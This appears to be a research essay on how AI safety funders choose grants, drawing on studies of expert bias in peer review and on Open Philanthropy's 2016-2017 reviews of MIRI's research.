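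In the replies to Muehlhauser, a commenter called Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less rigorously instead of hiring more people. Hazell thought AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. In the example, less rigour hurts the unfamiliar field badly if the funder keeps the same bar, but the field ends up better off than before if the funder also accepts weaker proposals, as in the last row. Faster decisions could therefore shift grants either towards or away from unfamiliar fields.

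Funders can also spend more with few staff by making bigger grants. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in the whole of 2025, while still describing staff time as its main constraint. Most of the grants above $20 million that it had made by then, across all catastrophic risks, were from 2026. Its recent grants included more than $70 million for Redwood Research, $68 million for Epoch AI and $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

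Redwood and Epoch had received money from the funder before. Funding people it already knows lets a busy team give out a lot of money quickly, and may well be a good approach. But a $400,000 liability study could take as long to investigate as a renewal a hundred times larger, especially if nobody on the team knows tort law. When a team is shorter on time than money, small projects in unfamiliar fields are the first to look like a poor use of its time.

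Funders that hand decisions to more people can make smaller grants. Manifund counted 226 Coefficient grants in AI safety for 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. Manifund made 234 grants totaling about $6 million, an average of about $26,000. It needed only one full-time employee because regrantors made many of the decisions.

Hazell said new staff could help through both their numbers and their knowledge. Even at Coefficient, after a decade of grantmaking, there were important areas that few people had examined closely. He found that a week or so of looking into one could turn up exciting opportunities. A capable generalist could sometimes find them just by being the first to look. He thought a background in a field such as information security could also let a grantmaker create projects that others couldn't. In November 2025 Open Philanthropy was recruiting both specialists and generalists.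 It had specialist posts on its technical team, and for other roles Rosenfeld and maura wanted "talented generalists, not subject-matter experts".

### A coalition with different staff and different aims

Humanity AI seems a natural comparison because its money comes from outside the AI safety community. It is a coalition of ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, that support the arts, education, labour, democracy and security. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced the coalition in October 2025. The commitment is $500 million over five years, which averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026. The foundations give some of this money through a pooled fund and the rest through their own programmes.

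The pooled fund's first grants supported very different work from Coefficient's. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) listed recipients of $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, for research and policy work on AI accountability; the Pulitzer Center, for helping journalists report on AI; and Kinfolk Tech, for a project on art, technology and collective memory. None of the nine grants on that list was for technical research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

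In September the coalition opened a further $10 million to applicants. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offered between $75,000 and $1 million for work led by the people AI affects, such as teachers, workers and artists. Technical projects such as audits and datasets could qualify, but pure research could not. Humanity AI (2026) also invited people who had never seen themselves as having a role in shaping AI, whom Coefficient's contacts would be unlikely to reach.

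The founders chose to support arts and labour deliberately, so their staff's backgrounds in those fields don't by themselves explain the grants, even though the match is what Coefficient's critics would predict. In Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, the president of one member foundation called AI's future a democratic challenge rather than a technical problem for engineers to solve. A grantmaker who believes that will turn down most alignment research, even if they have a doctorate in machine learning.

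The mission also influences who gets hired. Humanity AI's first executive director, Beth Goldberg, spent eight years leading research and development at Jigsaw, a Google incubator, after working on human rights and access to information at two civil society groups. Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026) announced her appointment on 29 July. By then the founders had chosen their priorities and the coalition had made its first grants, so her background can't explain either. The foundations' existing staff may have had some influence, but the foundations presumably hired many of them originally to work on the arts, education or labour.

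The comparison also does not divide neatly by discipline. The open call would exclude the three legal scholars because their project is only research, although they could be eligible as partners of a union that wanted to challenge AI surveillance at work. Excluding research-only projects is the reverse of the preference Green-Lowe saw in AI safety funders, and it does not depend on the scholars' training. Isolating the effect of staff would require giving Humanity AI's and Coefficient's grantmakers the same goal, budget and applications, and comparing their choices.

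## Experiments and statistical studies of expert reviewers

AI safety funders would struggle to arrange such a comparison, but researchers who study science funding have made similar ones. Public agencies keep records of who reviewed which application, and a few organisations have let researchers assign reviewers at random. The results help show whether evaluators favour their own field and whether they judge it more accurately. They are little help in assessing the complaint about advocacy, because almost all the proposals were for research or engineering.

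### Separating knowledge from partiality

Measuring an information gap and a familiarity bias in the same decisions requires knowing how good the rejected applications were. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, estimated this at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. She studied 93,558 applications for the agency's main project grant between 1992 and 2005, about a quarter of which were funded. Committees of working scientists, each covering a theme such as cellular signalling, scored the applications, and the NIH funded them almost entirely in order of score.

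Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To estimate an application's quality, she counted later citations to papers that the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review. The grant was very unlikely to have funded papers that appeared so soon. Applicants had usually done much of the work before they applied, so even rejected ones tended to publish it. Her measure therefore avoids the main weakness of the outcome test, which can only use funded projects.

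Imagine plotting the chance of funding against quality, with one line for applicants who are close to a reviewer and another for everyone else. If reviewers simply like work that resembles their own, the line for close applicants will be higher at every level of quality. If reviewers understand such work better, that line will be steeper, because a better application will do more to change their decision. Li estimated both effects with an equation of this form:

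chance of funding = a + b × quality + c × closeness + d × quality × closeness

Here c measures bias and d measures the extra information. Both can be positive at once, and Li found that both were.

Good scientists get cited more, so closeness to reviewers is partly a sign of quality, and Li first had to account for this. Without any adjustment, each additional close reviewer among a committee's permanent members was associated with a 3.3-point higher chance of funding. Adjusting for applicants' past publications and grants reduced this to 1.5 points. To remove any remaining effect of quality, Li used the difference in influence between permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and temporary ones. Permanent members have more influence because they typically do the first assessment of eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members do only one or two. The two groups are very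 similar as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li compared applicants who were close to the same number of reviewers but to different numbers of permanent members. Each additional close permanent member raised the chance of funding by 0.7 points, compared with an average chance of about 21 percent.

About 0.5 of those 0.7 points was bias, as much as an applicant would gain from a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. The information effect was also sizeable. A hundred more future citations raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.67 points if the only close reviewer was temporary, and by 1.09 points if that reviewer was permanent. The second effect is more than 50 percent larger, although *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) quotes a figure of 30 percent from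 a 2015 version of Li's paper.

Li then simulated what would have happened if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else. Only 2.7 percent of applications would have had a different result, and the funded projects would have produced two to three percent fewer papers and citations. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. So although reviewers close to applicants favoured their own area, the NIH would probably have lost a little by excluding them.

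Even a small bias could matter more if applicants expect it. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li worried that a field that looks like a club could put off students from minorities or rural institutions. Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, quotes her asking whether a researcher who expected the NIH to be biased against her field would still put effort into an application. Lawyers might likewise stop applying to AI safety funders, but Li's data can't show whether expecting bias deters applicants because they include only people who applied.

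Committees differed in how much they favored better applications, by much more than closeness could explain. At the median committee, a one-standard-deviation increase in quality raised an application's chance of funding by about 6 percent, and at a committee better than three quarters of the others it raised the chance by about 13 percent. At the worst quarter to a third of committees, better applications were less likely to be funded. Some of these committees may have had goals that citations don't measure, such as supporting new investigators.

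Citations may also hide some of the bias. If a whole subfield overrates its established scientists, it will both fund and cite them too much, and the funding will look justified. Li also compared only close specialists with slightly more distant ones, since everyone on a committee knew the general area. The information gap between an engineer and a lawyer is probably much larger, but her study can't show how much larger, or whether the bias would grow with it.

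### Lower scores from closer experts

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised experiment at a US medical school in which evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The team helped to run a grant competition for research ideas about endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the field as evaluators and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, for 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Applicants and evaluators didn't know each other's names, and the evaluators didn't know who else was scoring. Because the proposals were assigned at random, the specialists can't have received systematically weaker ones.

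Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. On a 10-point scale, they scored the closest proposals 1.1 points lower than the most distant ones. That difference is large, since the standard deviation of scores was 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators.

Boudreau and colleagues considered several explanations. If distance from a proposal's field only made evaluators less precise, close and distant evaluators would have given the same scores on average. If evaluators had been promoting their own field, the close ones would have given higher scores. The pattern also didn't look like an attempt to hold back rivals. They preferred the explanation that experts notice more in a proposal than outsiders do, and that much of what they notice is flaws. An engineer reading a plan to monitor an AI system might spot a flawed baseline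 and an unrealistic computing budget, whereas a legal scholar would miss both and might give the plan a higher score.

The experts' lower scores did not mean that their judgement was worse. Ranking the 150 proposals by only the closest evaluators' scores would have moved each one by more than 30 places on average. Boudreau and colleagues thought this ranking was more meaningful than one based on the average score of a larger, less expert group, especially for the best proposals.

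Evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, although a little novelty raised scores. The penalty for high novelty was about as large as the penalty for being closest to the evaluator's own expertise. This finding is less certain because researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping the rest of it the same. Very novel proposals may also be worse bets on average.

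Gallo and colleagues looked for the same harshness in ordinary reviews, where evaluators could see who was applying. They analysed 1,450 reviews of 725 biomedical applications from 2009 to 2012. Two reviewers scored each application's scientific merit and rated their own expertise, without discussing the application. Reviewers who rated themselves more expert gave worse scores, and the most and least expert differed by 0.84 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

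Most reviewers in Gallo and colleagues' study assessed only one application, so the self-described experts may just be stricter people. Boudreau and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because the same reviewers read proposals both close to and distant from their own expertise. Gallo and colleagues' study also had few real outsiders, as 90 percent of reviewers said they worked at least in the general area of the proposal. Expertise explained less than 3 percent of the variation in scores between applications and a similar share of the remaining variation.

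Senior reviewers' scores depended less on their expertise than junior reviewers' did, and expert reviewers marked down senior applicants less than junior ones. Gallo and colleagues suggest that reviewers may forgive flaws in the method when they know the applicant's record. A grantmaker who backs people and leaves the details to them would be doing something similar.

Experts don't always score more harshly. In *Community review*, which covered funding rounds in an open-science community, scores rose slightly with self-rated expertise (a correlation of 0.1). Whether reviewers were competing for the money mattered more than their expertise. Almost two thirds were also applicants, and they gave lower scores than the rest.

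### Whose scores predict results

These differences in scores don't show who was right. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) compares scores with later results at the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish funder mainly of medical and health research. As a private foundation, it resembles AI safety funders more than the NIH does, but it relies on committees of outside scholars instead of salaried grantmakers.

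Their data covered 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals from 2012 to 2018. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal matched the reviewer's own publications, and counted the closest quarter of matches as expert reviews. An endocrinologist, for example, would clearly count as an expert on a proposal about treating pre-diabetes in obese patients, would just qualify for one on gut bacteria and metabolism, and would fall well short for one on the brain.

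One study sorted reviewers' scores into five groups, from best to worst. When an expert's score was one group worse, the funded project went on to produce 20 percent fewer papers and receive 63 percent fewer citations. Non-experts' scores didn't reliably predict either outcome. Reviewers who had published in *Science* or *Nature* seemed to have somewhat more influence over funding, but their scores were no better at predicting results. A funder who asks a famous computer scientist about a legal argument may therefore be swayed by the reviewer's fame without getting a more accurate assessment.

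Experts' poor scores were more accurate than non-experts', but their top scores were less accurate. Experts also gave slightly better scores overall, unlike those in the medical school experiment. Franzoni and colleagues couldn't say why the experts' top scores were too high. Experts may overestimate how much their own field matters, favor proposals that confirm what they already believe, or deliberately promote their area. A preference for risky, novel ideas didn't seem to explain the high scores.

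These results are less certain than the sample size suggests. The researchers could observe results only for the 17.4 percent of proposals that the foundation funded. Funded projects with poor scores are unusual because the committee approved them despite a reviewer's doubts, so they are weak evidence about the many proposals that experts helped to reject. Franzoni and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that a reviewer's workload affects which proposals get funded, but not how well the research turns out. The foundation also chose reviewers partly for their expertise, so experts may have received more mainstream proposals, whose results are easier to predict. *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, a registered experiment, avoids this problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. Its fieldwork was due to run from December 2025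 to January 2026.

Even good evaluators may not be able to tell which proposals near the funding cut-off are better. *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) found that among funded NIH grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations. But according to Franzoni and colleagues, that study and a later reanalysis together suggest that scores predict results well for the top proposals and only weakly near the cut-off. A small bonus for a familiar field would also be most likely to change the decision there.

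### Judging work that crosses fields

Besides the engineer and the lawyer, possible judges of the liability study include people who know both law and machine learning, and people from neighbouring fields such as economics. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) describes a field experiment with NASA that compared such judges. The 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs for a robotic arm for Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station.

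Evaluators whose expertise spanned several of the relevant fields rated the designs as more novel than single-field specialists did, but about equally feasible. Evaluators from adjacent fields rated them higher on both. An analysis of 3,007 written comments suggested that evaluators first checked whether a design could work and then considered how it might be improved. Specialists were good at the first step but tended to miss improvements that drew on another field. The paper recommends using specialists to screen for feasibility and people with expertise in several fields to look for potential.

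This fits the medical school experiment, in which reviewers further from a proposal's subject rated it more generously. But a higher novelty rating is only better if the design really is more novel. A robotic arm also differs from a legal argument because engineers can build the arm and test whether it grips. Still, a lawyer who had worked at an AI company might see uses for the liability study that both a torts professor and an engineer would miss.

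Gallo and colleagues pointed out that other researchers had found that proposals crossing several fields were treated less favourably. If reviewers are generous outside their own field, these proposals should benefit, since no reviewer is likely to be an expert in every part of them. *Trust, transparency, and disciplinary alignment in research funding evaluations*, a 2026 case study of a Norwegian call for AI research centres, draws on earlier work to describe "disciplinary bias", in which committees mark down topics and methods outside their core expertise. A study of one call can't show how common this bias is, but it is closer to the complaint about AI safety funders than a comparison of subfields within medicine is.

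How a committee settles disagreements may help to explain why such proposals suffer. Franzoni and colleagues cite work by the sociologists Michèle Lamont and Katri Huutoniemi on how reviewers respect each other's areas of competence and, in difficult cases, often let the most specialised person make the final decision. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, experts' scores influenced funding more than other people's did. Before the foundation's committees met, staff set aside the proposals with the worst scores unless a committee member asked to keep one. If no member specialises in a proposal's field, someone from another field has to be interested enough to make that request.

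Specialists can disagree, which makes it riskier to let one of them decide. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found that experts chosen for a particular topic disagreed slightly more than general panel members, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Few reviewers were consistently generous or strict, and most disagreement depended on the application or had no identifiable source. Two torts professors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the liability study even if neither was biased or badly informed.

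Astronomers have found similar disagreement when deciding who gets to use a telescope. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which 172 applicants to the European Southern Observatory reviewed each other's proposals, without affecting who got time. When the researchers split each proposal's reviewers into two groups of three, only about 40 percent of the proposals that one group placed in the top quarter were also in the other's top quarter, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Results from the observatory's regular panels were about the same.

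Expertise did improve the advice that applicants received in that trial. They rarely found experts' comments unhelpful, and rarely found comments from non-experts or graduate students very helpful. But *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) found that applicants in a much larger exercise at the ALMA observatory in Chile rated comments from students and senior researchers about equally. About 90 percent of assignments matched the reviewer's expertise, so most of the students were reviewing topics they knew. A useful comment suggests that the reviewer understood the proposal, though it doesn't guarantee an accurate score.

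### How harshness and favouritism can coexist

The NIH reviewers and the medical school evaluators had different tasks, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. At the medical school, individuals scored anonymous ideas without discussing them. At the NIH, committees knew who was applying and could argue about the applications, and Li measured whether a reviewer had cited the applicant's earlier work. Gallo and colleagues point out that citing an applicant's work is different from working on the same topic. A reviewer might be hard on most proposals in her field and still speak up for a scientist whose results she uses.

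Reviewers can also be strict about a proposal's methods while being generous about its importance. Li quotes an NIH reviewer who said that someone who sees neurotoxicology as the exciting part of a field will think that people working on anything else aren't doing interesting science. Such a reviewer could find fault with every neurotoxicology proposal and still want the money to go to the best of them.

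A harsh expert can still fund more of her own field without any favouritism. A selective funder supports only proposals with very high scores, and a field's average score is a poor guide to how many of those it has. In the worked example, the evaluator's estimates of quality are twice as spread out in the familiar field as in the unfamiliar one, because she has better information about it. The table shows what happens if she also lowers or raises her estimate for every familiar proposal. These adjustments are illustrative and don't come from any of the studies.

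| Adjustment to familiar proposals | Familiar proposals funded | Unfamiliar proposals funded | Familiar field's share of grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 added | 28.8% | 1.3% | 96% |
| None | 13.2% | 1.3% | 91% |
| 0.5 taken off | 4.7% | 1.3% | 79% |
| 1 taken off | 1.3% | 1.3% | 50% |

Even when the reviewer deducts half a point from the familiar field, it gets almost four fifths of the grants. She would have to deduct a full standard deviation of true quality for the two fields to get equal shares. So the finding that experts score their own field lower is not, on its own, evidence that a team of engineers would fund fewer engineers.

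The studies only partly support this explanation. In Gallo and colleagues' data, experts' scores were lower and more spread out, as the example requires. But in the medical school experiment, closeness lowered the scores without spreading them out.

Harshness also matters less at the NIH because the agency converts each score into a percentile among applications to the same committee, so a committee that scores every application harshly doesn't reduce its field's funding. A funder that uses the same cutoff for engineering and legal proposals doesn't make this correction, which could weaken the case for hiring a specialist. In the worked example, if a lawyer with an error of 1 took half a point off every score, the share of legal proposals she funded would fall from 7.9 to 1.7 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for the generalist. She would choose much better projects than the generalist,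 with an average true quality of 1.75 compared with 1.16, but legal research would get hardly any more grants.

### From review committees to small foundation teams

All of these studies start with a set of proposals, so they can't detect selection that happens before there is anything to score. Much of the selection at Coefficient Giving happens at that earlier stage, because its staff find most projects themselves. A grantmaker could be stricter with engineers than with anyone else and still fund mostly engineering, because she had asked mostly engineers to apply.

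Grantmakers also know who is applying, often well. The NIH keeps reviewers out of decisions about their co-authors and colleagues, so Li's estimate of bias mostly leaves out personal loyalty, which may add to the bias. *Homophily in grant evaluations* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Holub, 2026) examined 37,073 applications to the European Research Council and found that reviewers gave higher scores to applicants who worked in the same country or shared their citizenship. Further checks suggested that neither better information nor similar tastes in research explained this. The study tested for shared nationality and location rather than shared discipline, but its result makes Karnofsky's warning about friends harder to dismiss. In AI safety, an engineer's friends are often engineers, so loyalty to friends could look like a preference for a field.

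Each person's judgement also matters more on a small team. An NIH committee has around 30 members, yet some committees choose much better than others. At Coefficient, two people usually decide. If individual grantmakers vary as much as NIH committees do, replacing one could change the quality of a portfolio more than removing familiarity bias entirely. That change would be hard to notice, because a single grantmaker may make too few grants for anyone to tell skill from luck.

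The main reason for caution in applying these studies to AI safety is that its fields are further apart. Most of the evidence comes from biomedicine, where even an outsider knows what a control group is. An engineer reading a law review article may not know what would count as a mistake, so the information gap between experts and outsiders is probably larger in AI safety than in these studies. It is harder to predict whether experts would also be harsher than outsiders. If experts are harsh because they notice faults, an engineer who notices none might be generous to a legal proposal, or might reject it because she distrusts an argument she can't check.

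Citations would be a poor measure of success for much of what AI safety funders support. A liability study might convince one judge but attract few citations, and a lobbying campaign may produce no papers at all. None of these researchers compared how career researchers and former lobbyists evaluate a campaign, so any prediction about the difference is a guess by analogy. An experienced lobbyist might spot more of the campaign's weaknesses, as the medical experts did with proposals in their field, or might favor people from the same profession.

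The Survival and Flourishing Fund may be in the best position to test whether recommenders' expertise affects their ratings. It could check whether the engineers among its recommenders, before any discussion, rate engineering projects higher or lower than the lawyers and economists do. This comparison wouldn't show whose ratings were right, and a dozen recommenders a year is a small sample. If each recommender also scored a few randomly chosen applications with the names removed, the fund could at least separate how much recommenders like a field from how much they like the people in it.

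## Advice from outside experts who do not decide

A grantmaker who can't judge a proposal may be able to ask an external advisor, an outside expert who gives an opinion but doesn't decide the grant. Open Philanthropy sought such opinions on an unusual scale in 2016, when it was considering a large grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it published much of what it heard. The case is relevant to which fields get funded because MIRI's research was close to mathematical logic, while the advisors Open Philanthropy relied on most worked mainly in machine learning.

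### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI studied how an ideal reasoner should think, including how it should handle logical uncertainty, which means putting sensible probabilities on mathematical statements that nobody has had time to work out. For example, nobody knows the digit of pi in position 10^100. By the usual rules of probability, the chance that it is a 7 must be 0 or 1, because the answer is fixed, but a sensible gambler would say 1 in 10. MIRI hoped that a theory of such reasoning would help people design advanced AI systems they could understand. The work often fell outside any academic subfield, and Open Philanthropy thought few people clearly had the background to assess it.

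Nick Beckstead, a program officer for scientific research, led the investigation. MIRI sent him five recent results that it considered noteworthy. Four had been written up, and two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors read each one. The advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who all had research jobs elsewhere. Beckstead's team also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The fifth result, logical induction, had not been written up, and MIRI asked to keep it confidential. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, assessed it.

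Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda as a whole, including many conversations with MIRI's staff. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers later had roughly one-thirtieth of that time for an entire application. Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions.

The academics and the advisors answered different questions. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, reprinted Beckstead's email explaining the plan in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). The academics would judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether the results improved anyone's understanding of reasoning. The advisors would say how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more results like them would reduce the risk from AI.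 A funder could split the review of the liability study in the same way, with a torts professor checking the legal argument and someone who knows AI companies saying whether the study would change what those companies do.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". After talking to the advisors, staff compared all of the output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisors also strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. AI has since advanced through deep learning, so their doubts about the research's relevance look better founded now than they did in 2016.

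Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but it gave $500,000 for one year. It gave some money despite the reviews because it wasn't confident in its own assessment, because MIRI had been early to describe the problem of aligning AI with human values, and because it wanted more people and more varied ideas in the field. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

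Staff felt they could have argued for any figure between zero and $1.5 million a year. The reviews had led them to rule out the largest sum, but they still had to pick a number, and they chose one they thought would accurately signal their attitude.

### A shortage of qualified judges

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), both advisors who assessed the paper that reviewers liked best said they weren't well qualified to judge its technical merit, though one found it impressive anyway. The paper was about software that checks proofs about similar software, which might one day let a program verify a new version of itself before installing it. The only academic who reviewed the paper called it an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately.

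Another paper was about predicting the results of very long computations. One academic thought an expert could reproduce its results in a couple of weeks and would then need a month or two to write up a correct argument. The other thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could derive them in a day or two. These estimates differ by a factor of at least ten, though Open Philanthropy had picked both academics for their relevant expertise.

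The outside reviews of that paper were still useful. One of the two advisors who reviewed it had called its technical quality reasonable, but one of the academics found specific gaps in the proof of the main result. Before the review, Soares had told Beckstead that he would be quite surprised if anyone said the result was wrong. Afterwards he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI posted clarifications. A specialist had noticed a flaw that an able researcher from a neighbouring area missed, which is consistent with the medical school experiment.

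### What MIRI predicted

Beckstead had asked Soares to forecast the reviews before they came in. Soares gave these odds that an outside reviewer would call each paper good:

| Subject of the paper | Odds of a "good" outside review | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Software that checks proofs about similar software | 10% | Impressive, an important milestone |
| Probabilities for unproved mathematical statements | 20% | Not very interesting or impressive |
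| Predicting the results of long computations | 8% | Gaps in the proofs, little that was new |
| Approximate answers to hard computations | 25% | Very mixed |

He was right to expect a cool reception, although the paper he gave the second-lowest odds did best. He gave odds of at least 40 percent to a game theory paper that Open Philanthropy left out of the review. Staff mainly wanted work by newer researchers, to see what another hire might contribute, and were wary of older work that Christiano might have helped write. Both reasons are sensible, but the choice of papers may have influenced the verdict as much as the choice of reviewers.

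MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had time for a much longer conversation. If that was true, the bad reviews were weak evidence, but a group with no progress to show could say the same thing. One sceptic who discussed the review online thought mediocre research was a simpler explanation than misunderstanding. Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, and Dewey had put in his 100 hours, so the sceptic struggled to imagine a fairer review.

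MIRI's director took some of the blame. Partway through, Dewey had written up his understanding of the research, and the draft showed that he had taken many ideas quite differently from how the director thought he had explained them. The two sides had also misunderstood each other about the forecasts. The director later recalled that Open Philanthropy took him to mean that the academics' opinions would reveal little about MIRI's work, when he had meant that these particular papers revealed little about it, no matter who read them. If people who knew each other and had months to talk could misunderstand each other this way, a grantmaker and an advisor could easily do so in a short phone call about an unfamiliar proposal.

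MIRI (2016) described the reviews as "generally negative" but reasonable. It added that two of the papers the academics disliked had led directly to logical induction, which the academics never saw.

### One enthusiastic review

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The yearly rate of $1.25 million was 2.5 times that of the first grant and close to the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016. A main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety. The researcher had an outstanding reputation in the field and with at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Staff had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's research.

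On balance, the advisors' opinions left staff still sceptical that the research was valuable, but more confident that it had a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable. Staff had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so they worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

Letting one enthusiast outweigh several doubters can make sense when most reviewers would be unimpressed by good and bad work alike. Suppose an unusual piece of research has a 50 percent chance of being good, and a reviewer has a 20 percent chance of being enthusiastic if it is good and a 5 percent chance if it isn't. An unimpressed reviewer then lowers the probability that it is good only to 46 percent, but an enthusiastic one raises it to 80 percent. It takes about eight unimpressed reviewers to cancel out one enthusiast.

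But the funder has to count everyone it asked. If only one of twelve independent reviewers is enthusiastic, the probability falls to 38 percent. A funder that keeps asking until someone likes a project will eventually find such a person, even for a bad project. Open Philanthropy's position was less clear-cut than either case, because most of the earlier reviewers had read different papers.

Dewey was still unconvinced earlier in 2017. He put the chance that MIRI's kind of theory would significantly help researchers build safe AI at about 10 percent, and was ambivalent about paying MIRI to do more of it. Dewey had spent the most time on the question, but his view seems to have counted for less than that of a new reviewer with an excellent reputation. It isn't clear that this was a mistake. A 10 percent chance of significant help is attractive to a funder that bets on a few great successes,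 and Dewey himself wanted some of this research to continue.

The new grant depended partly on other people's judgement. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), it covered half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, on condition that MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere. The sceptic had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of MIRI's research would be no more favourable than the first. He lost, and the winner had him donate the money to MIRI.

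Open Philanthropy's next large grant to MIRI, in 2019, followed a different procedure, in which a committee's combined judgements set the amount.

### Standards that advisors bring with them

When a funder picks advisors, it also picks the standards they will apply. The four technical advisors had recently written a paper with two other researchers on practical safety problems in AI. MIRI noted at the time that Open Philanthropy had said it wanted to fund work related to that paper. The advisors were therefore comparing MIRI's approach with one they had helped to define.

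Some of the reviews that Open Philanthropy published reflect the advisors' field. One advisor gave, as an example of good research in the area, a fix for a popular learning algorithm that systematically overestimated the value of its options. Another listed research that did more than MIRI's paper to address reasoning with limited computing power. The advisor called the list a very biased sample, and it included work by Christiano and Steinhardt, two of the four people Open Philanthropy had asked for advice.

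The academics had their own standards. One disclosed working on a nearby topic and found it more interesting than the direction of MIRI's paper. The same reviewer wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", while admitting to having only skimmed their other papers. Soares replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions that didn't suit established methods, because it expected to add more there than in areas where academics were already making progress.

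This doesn't prove that the advisors were unfair, since people who know a field well naturally cite their own and their colleagues' work, and they may be right that their approach is better. In the same review, an advisor can supply knowledge that the staff lack and also favor familiar work. Open Philanthropy noticed, for example, that Christiano had thought about these problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. It suggested that he might understand the work better, but he had also collaborated with MIRI, so he may simply have shared more of its outlook.

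The choice of which field to consult can even determine how staff interpret a lack of interest. Dewey observed that few AI researchers championed MIRI's theories of reasoning, and that few professional philosophers championed its theory of rational decision-making. He counted the AI researchers' lack of interest as evidence against the theories of reasoning, but attributed the philosophers' lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication, because a handful of philosophers who had seriously examined the decision theory thought well of it. If Open Philanthropy had asked mostly logicians about MIRI's other work, he might have found a similar handful who thought well of that work.

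The second grant also depended on machine learning. The reviewer who helped change Open Philanthropy's mind had so much influence partly because of a reputation in machine learning, even though logical induction is a result about probability and proof. The equivalent for the three legal scholars would be a funder taking an interest in their liability study only after a famous computer scientist had praised it.

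### Informal advice about politics

Funders rarely leave such a full record of the advice they take about political advocacy. Grantmakers talk to contacts in Washington, and one Survival and Flourishing Fund recommender mainly deferred to such contacts about the Center for AI Policy. Outsiders usually don't learn whom grantmakers asked or what those people said. This evidence is about differences between research and advocacy, not between academic disciplines.

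One of Green-Lowe's two objections to the practice was that funders often consulted newcomers. Someone in their first year in Washington may have little access to candid conversations between powerful people. If they have seen Congress only when the two parties shared control of it, they could badly misjudge what happens when one party controls everything. He argued that effective altruism has few senior political advocates, so the people with the closest personal ties to funders tend to be newcomers. He accepted that grantmakers discount inexperienced advisors' views somewhat, but suspected that friendship would make them discount those views too little.

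His evidence was private, so readers can't check how common the problem is. It also fits poorly with the account of the former grantee who complained about policy funding in 2022. That person had gathered that funders wanted very senior people, with perhaps 20 years of experience, to lead new policy projects. Many people in policy were less keen on this, because senior figures bring political baggage. A funder could demand experience from its grantees and not from its advisors, but that would be odd.

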